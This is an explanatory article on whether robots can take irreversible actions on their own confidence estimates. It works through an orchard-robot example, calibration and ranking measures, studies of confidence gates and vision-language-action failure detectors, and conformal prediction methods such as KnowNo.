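# Whether robots can act on their own uncertainty estimates when an action cannot be undone

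## The question and the terms it needs

Robots on farms, building sites and battlefields meet situations that their designers did not foresee. Many of them estimate how likely each of their judgements is to be right. A designer can use this estimate as a gate, so that the robot acts when the estimate is above a threshold and asks a person when it is below. Such a gate raises little difficulty when someone can reverse the action, but roboticists, safety engineers and lawyers disagree about whether it is good enough when nobody can.

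An imaginary orchard robot carries a saw and looks for a contagious, fatal tree disease. It examines a tree, computes 97% confidence that the tree is diseased, and can then either fell the tree or ask the farmer. Asking takes a little of the farmer's time, counted here as a loss of 1. Felling a healthy tree is a loss of 500 on the same scale, because the farmer loses the tree and the fruit it would have borne for years. The example assumes for now that the farmer answers at once and is always right. If the 97% is accurate, three in every hundred trees with that figure are healthy. Felling all hundred gives a loss of 3 × 500 = 1,500, and asking about all hundred gives a loss of 100. So 97% confidence is far from enough to justify felling without asking, though it would be enough if felling a healthy tree were a loss of 20.

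### Which actions count as irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense. Some of the most careful work on this definition concerns software agents, programs in which a language model operates files, websites and databases. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort these agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read data to R4, which includes disclosure to outsiders and any call that their classifier does not recognise. They count an action as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the actor can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets these conditions, but a public message does not once people have read it, even if its author deletes it. Felling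 an apple tree fails the first condition because nobody could rebuild the tree from a photograph or scan.

The farmer can only compensate, by planting a sapling and waiting. Waghmare and Sufi treat compensation as a separate class, where the result differs from the original by a bounded amount that the person concerned accepts. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate screen interfaces, has a similar category between reversible and irreversible actions. The sapling is hard to classify under either scheme. After some years the farmer has a bearing tree again but has lost several harvests. Many farmers would accept that outcome for one of a thousand trees, but few would for the last specimen of an old variety.

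Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, which depend largely on how much it takes to undo an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) formalizes this for planning problems in which an action can have several outcomes. Earlier definitions covered only whether a planner could undo an action, and the paper adds a budget for doing so. In its example of an online purchase, returning the item costs 10 and every other step costs 1. An action is weakly reversible within a budget if some possible sequence of outcomes leads back to the starting state within that budget. It is strongly reversible if the planner has a policy that guarantees a return within the budget. For example, if a pruned limb may regrow in two seasons, pruning it is weakly reversible within a budget of two seasons. If the cut may also let in rot that kills the tree, pruning is not strongly reversible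 within any budget.

A failed physical action can change positions, contacts and materials and use up supplies without leaving a complete record of these effects, according to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey comparing agents on computers with agents in robot bodies. A program can often use logged pages to recover, although the survey notes that some digital transactions are also final. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for a mistaken action that has no exact inverse. The paper proposes giving the agent better tools beforehand or planning to postpone the irreversible steps. For example, the orchard robot could mark suspect trees with paint all week and fell them on Friday.

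People can still disagree about where a given action belongs. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 software tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and rated 148 tools, giving 75 the same class as the draft and 67 a higher one. One co-author's assisted review is weak evidence about which classes are right, but the disagreements come partly from assumptions that any such list has to make, such as who may have seen a change and who can repair it.

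Not acting can be irreversible too. A neighbouring tree that catches the disease overnight is as lost as one that the robot fells by mistake. Suppose the farmer is asleep, and a diseased tree left standing until morning has a 10% chance of infecting one healthy neighbour. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.97 × 0.10 × 500 = 48.5, plus 1 for the question, while the expected loss from felling now is 0.03 × 500 = 15. With these numbers, asking is the better choice only if the chance of spread before the farmer answers is below about 3%.

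### Confidence, calibration and the gate

The 97% is a confidence estimate, a number the robot computes for how likely its own judgement is to be right. There are many ways to get one, some of them crude. In a prompt from *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), a language model that plans for a kitchen robot chooses an action and then has to give its confidence in that action, as a percentage and nothing else. That percentage may not match how often the model is actually right.

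Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. If the orchard robot is well calibrated, nine in ten of the trees it rates as 90% likely to be diseased are diseased. Calibration describes groups of judgements, so it doesn't identify which of those trees are healthy. It also doesn't require much skill. In an orchard where 60% of the trees are diseased, a robot that outputs 60% for every tree is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its estimates don't distinguish diseased trees from healthy ones.

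The threshold is the confidence above which the robot acts without asking. The worse a mistake is compared with the inconvenience of asking, the higher the threshold has to be. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses two measures to judge such a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases in which the robot acts without deferring, and selective accuracy is the share of those cases in which it is right. Say the orchard robot has flagged 1,000 trees as diseased and its threshold is 95%. If 300 trees clear the threshold, coverage is 30%. If 291 of those 300 are diseased, selective accuracy is 97%. When the confidence estimate is useful, raising the threshold lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy. If selective accuracy stays flat as the threshold rises, the estimate is not separating good judgements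 from bad ones, and the farmer spends time answering questions without making the robot's own decisions more accurate.

Below the threshold the robot defers instead of acting alone. It asks a person, waits, or falls back to some safe behaviour, such as painting a mark on the trunk and driving on. Which of these helps depends on the source of the doubt, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns that a single confidence score can obscure that source. If the farmer tells the robot to clear the bad trees by the gate and the orchard has two gates, the robot should ask which gate the farmer meant. If it cannot tell whether its last cut went through, it should look again. If the saw cannot reach the trunk, neither asking nor looking again will help much, and the robot needs another tool or plan.

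Every figure so far depends on the conditions in which the robot was tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. Suppose the orchard robot was tested in July, when yellow leaves meant disease. In October healthy leaves turn yellow too, and the robot may still report 97% confidence that healthy trees are diseased. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a proposal for a decision gate on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, cites earlier work in which calibration degraded under such shifts. Corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

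### Confirmation, supervision and prior authorisation

A demand for a "human in the loop" can refer to different arrangements. Under confirmation, a person approves a specific action before the machine takes it. For example, the farmer looks at a picture of tree 214 and agrees to the felling. Under supervision, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it, as when the farmer walks behind the robot with a stop button. Under prior authorisation within limits, a person approves the kinds of target or task, the area and the duration in advance, and the machine chooses the individual actions. For example, the farmer permits the robot to fell any diseased tree in the north field until Friday and does not stay to watch.

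If the robot is wrong about tree 214, confirmation gives the farmer a chance to catch the mistake before the cut. Supervision gives that chance only if the farmer is attentive and quick. Prior authorisation gives no such chance, although the farmer has at least kept the robot out of the south field.

Arguments about machines that act alone often confuse these arrangements, especially in the debate on weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. That definition includes weapons whose operator can step in and stop an engagement. The directive classifies weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old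 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision.

The same drone could operate under either supervision or confirmation. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which finds the various terms "routinely conflated", describes the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator who supervises, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each potential target, which is confirmation.

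### Accuracy, sufficiency and responsibility

The question of whether the robot may fell the tree on its own includes several others. One is whether the estimate is accurate, meaning that 97 in 100 such trees are diseased in this orchard and in this month. Testers can check this, within limits set by how much data they have and how closely the orchard resembles the test conditions.

An accurate estimate may not be enough to decide whether the robot should act. The calculation at the beginning assumed that the 97% was accurate and still came out against felling. A better test of the robot's camera would not have changed the result, which depended on the ratio between the two costs, and those costs reflect what the farmer cares about. Derner bases CATWAY on this distinction between the model's estimates and the operator's values, and treats the entries in its cost table as preferences rather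 than estimates. Chen and colleagues likewise hold that, besides calibrated confidence, the robot should weigh the resources another observation would take, the chance that it would resolve the doubt, how reversible the action is and the consequences of a mistake. Both accounts assume that some weighing of costs is the right way to decide, which many critics of autonomous weapons deny.

The remaining question is who is responsible for an error. Suppose a well-calibrated robot fells trees only at 99.9% confidence and cuts down a healthy one, as it will about once in a thousand fellings. The farmer set the costs, a manufacturer built the classifier, and a contractor ran the tests. We cannot tell which of them is responsible from the error rate, however low it is. If a person confirmed the felling, that person is at least an obvious candidate. Responsibility is less clear when a person authorised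 the action in advance. Just Security gives a military example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks and strikes unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

### The main positions

One camp holds that a robot may take an irreversible action alone once its confidence exceeds a threshold that reflects how harmful each error would be and has held up in testing. Derner's gate takes this approach. In tests on written scenarios with three small language models, it carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. That result is encouraging, but no robot moved in those tests, and the standard weighting treats the worst error as only twenty times as bad as a needless question, far below the farmer's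 ratio of 500.

Others would have a person confirm every irreversible action, however confident the machine is. Waghmare and Sufi's default gate for software agents comes close to this. It requires approval before any action in the upper three of their five classes, regardless of the model's confidence. When they applied a version of the gate to records of 1,209 harmless runs, it would have interrupted them for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

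The last position is that some actions must never rest on a machine's estimate, however accurate. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a 2026 revision allows the department's chief AI officer to grant waivers even for prohibited uses. Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for an international treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems.

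## How a robot estimates its own confidence

The orchard robot calculates its 97% confidence from a camera image. Its classifier, a neural network, turns the image into a few raw scores, one for each condition in its training data. A further step converts those scores into a single figure. Engineers can do this step in several ways, which differ in how much computing they need and which mistakes they can reveal.

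### Scores from a single pass

Suppose the classifier distinguishes diseased, frost-damaged and healthy trees, and its raw scores for one image are 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The softmax function converts raw scores z into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For this tree the result is 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, which add up to one. The simplest confidence estimate is the largest of these, about 93%. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score known as least confidence. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest, here 0.88. Entropy uses the whole list:

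H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share.

These scores can rank trees differently. If one tree gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 and another gets 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, their top probabilities are equal. The first tree is more doubtful by margin (0.02 against 0.25), but the second is more doubtful by entropy (1.04 against 0.78). With only two classes, the scores always rank trees the same way, so it doesn't matter which score the engineer picks.

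All of them take little computation, since they need only one image and one pass through the network. Their main weakness is that softmax divides all the probability among the classes it has. A tree scorched by lightning still gets three probabilities that add up to one, and the first could be 0.93.

Neural networks also tend to be overconfident on familiar images. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out examples. A constant of 2 lowers the 93% above to 72%. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues showed that networks tend to be overconfident and that temperature scaling helps, as long as the images resemble those used to choose the constant.

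### Repeated passes and ensembles

Another approach is to vary the network and see whether the answer changes. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step of training. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so that 30 passes over the same image give 30 slightly different lists of probabilities. The robot can average the lists and compute the entropy of the average, or it can measure how much the lists vary. Running 30 passes takes more computation than running one. The variants also all come from one trained network, so they can share its mistakes. If every yellow-leaved tree in the training images was diseased, all 30 passes may classify a healthy tree with yellow autumn leaves as diseased.

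An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. The robot runs the image through each network, averages the probabilities and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks, which is partly why *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) leaves ensembles out of its comparison. However, ensembles' confidence estimates seem to be more reliable when conditions change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* summarises a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles stayed calibrated under distribution shift, while corrections applied after training fell short. The networks in an ensemble can still make the same mistakes, because they usually learn from the same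 images.

### Confidence from a language model

Some robots use a language model to choose the next step. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The robot can list its options as A to D, ask the model for a letter, and use the probability of that letter as its confidence in that option. This takes one pass through the model but requires access to its token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It also works less well for free text, because the probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings.

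Sampled votes let a robot estimate its confidence without access to the model's internals. The robot puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. If eight answers are "fell the tree", the confidence is 80%. This takes ten runs and measures confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. A model with a consistent misconception will also give the same wrong answer all ten times, which counts as 100% confidence.

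The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. The evidence on such stated confidence is mixed. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which stated confidence could be better calibrated than sampling in language models tuned on human feedback. Models that also take images did much worse and were severely overconfident. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence on the same predictions in two small models, using degraded images. It found that internal confidence helped identify wrong answers, but stated confidence did not. Temperature scaling did not help because, according to the paper, rescaling probabilities cannot add information about which answers are wrong.

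These methods are hard to transfer to the networks that now control many robot arms. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) gives several reasons. A robot needs a confidence estimate before it finishes acting, whereas a language model can complete its answer first. Sampling ten complete attempts may be impossible in the physical world, and certainly is if the first attempt can't be undone, such as felling a tree. Current vision-language-action models, which map camera images and instructions to robot movements, also can't reliably answer questions about their own confidence.

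### What the doubt is about

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world. A photograph taken at dusk, for example, may be too blurred for any classifier to tell whether an apple tree is diseased. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training, so it can arise even with a sharp photograph if the apple variety was missing from the training data. Better light can reduce the first kind, while more training images or a question to the farmer can reduce the second.

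A single softmax probability mixes noise with the model's ignorance, but an ensemble can partly separate them. For example, two networks might have to choose between diseased and healthy. If both output 50% for diseased, each is undecided. If one outputs 98% and the other 2%, each is nearly certain, but they disagree. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so its entropy is 1 bit. The average of the two networks' individual entropies, which measures noise, is 1 bit when both are undecided and 0.14 bits when they disagree. The remaining 0.86 bits in the second case come from the disagreement and measure ignorance.

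The same reasoning applies to movements. Many robot controllers generate actions with some randomness, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the spread of actions from one fixed model mostly reflects noise. Its method therefore makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how far the resulting actions diverge. This approximates an ensemble without training several models, and it gave competitive results on a real robot handling an unfamiliar object. However, agreement between the variants doesn't show that the action is correct.

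The classifier's 97% covers only the diagnosis. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* separates whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effect and whether its picture of the world still matches reality. If there is also a 98% chance that this is a tree the farmer meant and a 98% chance that the trunk falls where the robot planned, and the three are independent, the probability that everything goes right is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 93%.

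Even if a score covered all three, the robot could not use it to choose between asking the farmer, looking again and changing its plan, because an overall 93% doesn't show which of the three the doubt comes from.

### Calibration and ranking

Testers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort judgements into bins by confidence and, in each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of judgements that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

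ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of judgements in bin m and N is the total. Suppose the orchard robot flags 100 trees:

| Trees in bin | Average confidence | Actually diseased | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 45 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 60% | 13 (65%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.065, so confidence is off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The robot is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest, and both errors add to the ECE.

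An average of this kind is a poor guide to irreversible actions, which depend on the highest confidence levels. Suppose a robot is 99.9% confident that each of 1,000 trees is diseased, but only 99% of them are. The ECE for this group is 0.009, which would be an excellent result in any of the studies below. But felling them all destroys ten healthy trees instead of the one the robot predicted. The loss is 5,000 instead of 500, while asking the farmer about every tree would have cost 1,000.

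A gate also needs the uncertainty score to rank likely errors above likely successes. The standard measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct judgement. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A well-calibrated estimator can still fail to rank likely successes above likely failures. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimators on a simulated robot arm, including one that gave every attempt the same score, the average success rate. This estimator had the lowest ECE of the four methods in that comparison, 0.017, but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A gate using it would either let every attempt through or stop them all. The paper's own method had a worse ECE, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876.

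A robot can also rank trees well but be poorly calibrated. If an engineer halves every score from a well-calibrated robot, this ruins the calibration but keeps the trees in the same order. The robot could still act on the tenth it is most confident about and would pick the same trees, but it could no longer read the expected error rate off the score. The gate is useful only if the ranking is good, and the engineer also needs good calibration, or a separate test of the error rate, to know where to put the threshold.

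*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) examined whether two models, Qwen and InternVL, were more confident when they were right. Qwen consistently was, but InternVL's pattern varied with the type of input and the amount of history it received. According to the paper, even Qwen's result does not show whether its confidence percentages match its actual accuracy.

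### Whether the choice of estimator matters

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, asked how much difference these estimators make to the decisions of a gate. They trained one type of network to recognise human activities from video and other sensors, the sort of judgement an assistive robot might act on. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | What the network recognises | Classes | Test samples | Accuracy | Accuracy at which ranking became reliable |
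|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | Actions filmed from the wearer's viewpoint | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | Daily activities, from motion sensors and gaze | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |
| GTEA | Activities recorded with gaze tracking | 20 | 1,954 | about 46% | about 33% |

The last column comes from an experiment in which they retrained the network on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times for each amount. They then computed the rank correlation between uncertainty and error for each version, which is zero if the two are unrelated. They counted a network as competent for gating when all three runs had a correlation reliably above zero and differed little. At accuracies below those in the table, the correlation was weak and changed from run to run. A robot that is often wrong may therefore also be bad at detecting when it is wrong, so a confidence gate may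 not make up for a poor classifier.

The required accuracy varies too much between datasets to serve as a general rule. Gaus and colleagues call the figures operating markers and suggest that they depend on factors such as how much the classes overlap. The criterion is also low, since it requires only a positive and stable correlation, and a score can meet it without being very useful.

The researchers then compared seven estimators. Four came from a single softmax pass: entropy, margin, least confidence and the closely related variation ratio. Two used 30 passes with dropout, one measuring entropy and the other the variance between passes. The last was the entropy of a three-network ensemble. On EGO4D, the rank correlations ranged from 0.264 to 0.300 and the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.673, with the ensemble highest and dropout entropy lowest. When they set the thresholds so that every estimator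 led to action in the same share of cases, each of the other six produced the same decision as softmax entropy, to act or to defer, in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases.

The confidence threshold affected accuracy much more than the choice of uncertainty measure did. Acting on every EGO4D prediction gave an error rate of 36.5%, and acting only on the most confident tenth cut this to 19.9%. Switching from entropy to margin changed the accuracy of executed actions by less than half a percentage point.

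This is good news for most gates, because the scores that need the least compute do about as well as those that need more. It is less reassuring for a gate that acts very rarely. At 10% coverage, 97.8% agreement means that two estimators share about nine in ten of the cases on which they act. At 1% coverage, two estimators could act on entirely different cases and still agree 98% of the time, because both defer on nearly everything. The orchard robot, with its ratio of 500, would operate near the low end of coverage. An error rate of 19.9% is also far too high for it, because the expected loss is about 100 per felling, against 1 for a question.

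Gaus and colleagues also used the EGO4D network to control a simulated robot that had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When they compared four of the estimators at the same level of autonomy, about 40%, the collision rates were nearly identical. When the robot deferred, driving straight on instead of waiting safely substantially increased both collisions and cost.

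The simulation is a limited test of robot behaviour. The researchers assigned the seven activities to the three directions by the remainder when the class number is divided by three, so the link between the network's input and the robot's action was arbitrary. Each run involved one simple choice rather than a chain of actions in which errors build up, and no physical robot took part. The researchers describe the simulation as a check on the consequences of acting and deferring, and do not claim to have estimated the risk of a real system. They tried different ratios of the penalty for an error to the penalty for deferring, but none above 20.

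### Degraded images and new classes

The same study tested two kinds of distribution shift. In one, the activities were familiar, but the researchers damaged the recordings by dropping frames, adding random noise or shuffling frames, at five levels of severity. They kept the threshold that gave 80% coverage on clean data.

With half the frames missing, accuracy on iAssist fell from 96.3% to 93.5%, uncertainty rose, and the gate reduced the error rate from 3.47% to 0.10%. On GTEA, the error rate was 56% with or without the gate. The network's accuracy there was well above the 33% in the table, so passing that mark evidently does not guarantee a useful gate. Random noise and shuffled frames barely changed the uncertainty scores on EGO4D.

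The iAssist result is easier to rely on than the one for EGO4D with missing frames, where the paper reports that the gate cut errors from 38.8% to 11.5%. The paper does not explain this drop, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% error rate for the most confident tenth of the clean data. Even if the gate never deferred on a correct case, it would have had to defer on at least 31% of cases to reach 11.5%, and with a rank correlation of only 0.3 it would have had to defer on many more.

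In the other test, which had more worrying results, the researchers removed a fifth of the classes from training and found that the network was no less confident when shown them. The AUROC for telling new classes from known ones was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D. The paper describes these results as near chance, but notes that the EGO4D figure is well below it. On EGO4D, the average top probability was 74% for activities that were not in the training data and 66% for those that were. This is probably because the new activities shared movements and objects with familiar ones, so the network confidently assigned them to the nearest known class. When the researchers held out the rarest classes instead, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 0.67.

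An orchard robot trained on one disease and on healthy trees could fail in the same way. Leaves scorched by harmless herbicide drift may look more like the disease than many diseased leaves do. Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably help, because the scorched trees could be among the robot's most confident diagnoses. Gaus and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism for detecting unfamiliar classes, or a conservative fallback when someone suspects such classes are present.

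### Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models provide more direct evidence than the activity classifiers, which did not move anything. Most of this evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bowls, opens drawers and so on. OpenVLA, a widely used model, describes each movement with seven tokens, one for each direction of motion or rotation and one for the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the first movement and treated the average as the chance that the whole task would succeed.

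Across 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 attempts each, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA had the highest ECE, on long tasks, where it succeeded in 53% of attempts. However, a high success rate did not ensure good calibration. UniVLA completed 97% of one task set but had an ECE of 0.162.

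Averaging OpenVLA's confidence over 20 paraphrases of the instruction lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on one task set from 0.088 to 0.053. The paraphrases also changed the proposed movement. Depending on the task set, only 10% to 43% of them led to exactly the same first motion, though the differences were mostly small. Some of the robot's apparent uncertainty about the scene may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing. Calibration also varied by up to a factor of two between directions of movement, which cannot be seen in the averaged score. Correcting each direction separately reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

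The timing of the estimate matters most for irreversible actions. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or got worse. The token probabilities reflect confidence in the next movement, which can be high even after the task has become impossible. In one simulated attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot then knocked the bottle over. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot approach and look, then stopping it if confidence is low just before it touches something. They present this rule as an illustration, and in another of their examples it would have interrupted a successful attempt.

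Token probabilities are also poor at ranking failures. *SAFE* (2025) compared them with small detectors trained on the model's internal activity during successful and failed attempts. On simulated tasks that the detectors had not seen in training, OpenVLA's token scores had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, and the trained detectors reached 0.72 to 0.73. For another model, π0-FAST, token scores had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69, and the detectors reached 0.80 to 0.84. The detectors also ranked failures well on a real arm, in 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. Disagreement between sampled actions was a better signal than token scores on average, but generating ten actions instead of one made the models about 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

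Training can make the token probabilities themselves reflect success. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) adjusted OpenVLA so that its tokens had higher probabilities in successful attempts than in failed ones. The AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but the success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple detector that did not change the robot's behaviour reached 0.64, and with only 100 test cases the difference between 0.64 and 0.73 could be due to chance. Adjusting a robot's controller to improve its confidence estimates is risky if it also makes the robot slightly worse at the task.

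Collecting failures to train a detector is hard to justify when the failures are irreversible. A forestry robot, for example, might have to fell a few hundred healthy trees to provide them. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two signals that need no examples of failure. The first measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. The second compares the plans the robot makes as it repeatedly plans several movements ahead. If each new plan contradicts the last, something is probably wrong. An alarm goes off if either signal crosses its threshold.

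They tested this on six real tasks and on a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. Results depended heavily on the model. In the altered scenes, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.94 for one model and 0.72 for another. Combining the signals was usually the safest choice but not always the best. On a real kitchen task, comparing plans alone scored 0.99 for one model, while the combined signals scored 0.74. The method can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its internal activity nor its plans look unusual. For example, it may not raise an alarm if the farmer said "the north field" and the robot is confidently felling trees in the south field.

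Huang and colleagues likewise start from successful demonstrations and measure how closely the current attempt resembles them. They then use a small number of labelled successes and failures to convert this measure into a probability. For each altered version of LIBERO, they refitted the conversion using outcomes from that version, and the ECE stayed between 0.02 and 0.04. Because of the refitting, this is weaker evidence that calibration can survive distribution shift than the low ECE suggests. A robot entering an unfamiliar orchard would have no such outcomes until it, or someone else, had made some decisions there.

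They also tested whether asking for help at the right time improves results. On one LIBERO task set, briefly calling in an expert controller in 10% of attempts, chosen using the confidence score, raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%. Choosing the attempts at random raised it only to 89.7%. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that a confidence score can identify where help is useful. But the researchers chose the attempts using complete recordings, while a working robot would have to decide without knowing how the attempt would continue.

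Their average ECE was 0.10 over 151 attempts at three tasks on a real arm. It was lowest for putting a toy duck into a cooker, at 0.05, and highest for folding towels, at 0.16, where the robot succeeded half the time. Errors of that size are tolerable with towels because a towel can be folded again. For the orchard robot, the difference between 99.9% and 99% was enough to make felling without asking the worse choice, and that difference is less than a tenth of the arm's average error.

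## What a statistical guarantee covers and how much data it needs

The calibration errors measured on real robots are too large for the orchard robot to treat its own percentages as accurate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does not need them to be accurate. It turns any confidence score into a set of options that contains the right one at an average rate the user chooses, and the mathematical proof of this makes no assumption about the quality of the score. If the set contains only one option, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks a person.

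### The method step by step

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in a textbook draft, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The engineer trains the classifier on one part of the labelled data, keeps n other cases for calibration, and then does the following:

1. Choose ε, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the right option. Call each such case a miss.
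2. Give every calibration case a score that is high when the classifier did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, keep every option whose score is at most q, which means every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

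Suppose the engineer has laboratory results for nine calibration trees, with scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The farmer accepts misses in 20% of cases. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is 0.60 and the robot keeps every condition with a probability of at least 0.40.

| New tree | Diseased | Frost-damaged | Healthy | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
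| A | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Diseased | Fells the tree |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | Diseased, frost-damaged | Asks |
| C | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | None | Asks |

At ε = 10%, q rises to 0.85 and the robot keeps every option above 0.15, so tree C now has three options instead of none. Nine cases are too few for ε = 5%, because the rule requires the tenth smallest of nine scores. The method then treats q as infinite, so the robot keeps every option and asks about every tree.

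If the new tree comes from the same source as the nine calibration trees, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the right option is in the set. In general, the chance is at least k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − ε. This argument also holds for a poor classifier, which produces high scores, a high q, large sets and many questions. Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the right option "coverage", which is a different quantity from the coverage of a gate.

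### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, gives the model the instruction and a text description of the scene. The model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. The probability the model assigns to each option's letter serves as that option's confidence score.

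In one example, a person asked the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl were on the counter. The model gave the plastic bowl a score of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, and no other option scored above 0.08. Only the two bowls scored above the calibrated cut-off of 0.21, so the robot asked which one the person meant. Metal in a microwave can start a fire, so a wrong guess could have caused irreversible damage.

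KnowNo took its cut-off from 400 calibration scenarios. The simple proof averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, but a robot has only one, and if that draw was unlucky, the robot keeps a bad cut-off for every later decision. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred would leave the true rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated to a stricter target, so that the promised rate holds with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set. For a promised rate of 85%, that means calibrating for misses in about 11% of cases instead of 15%.

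They tested the system in simulation and on three real robot setups. These are the two for which they also measured the planner without any help:

| Test | Target | Right plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help | Right plans without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sorting toy food, 50 trials | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 41% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |

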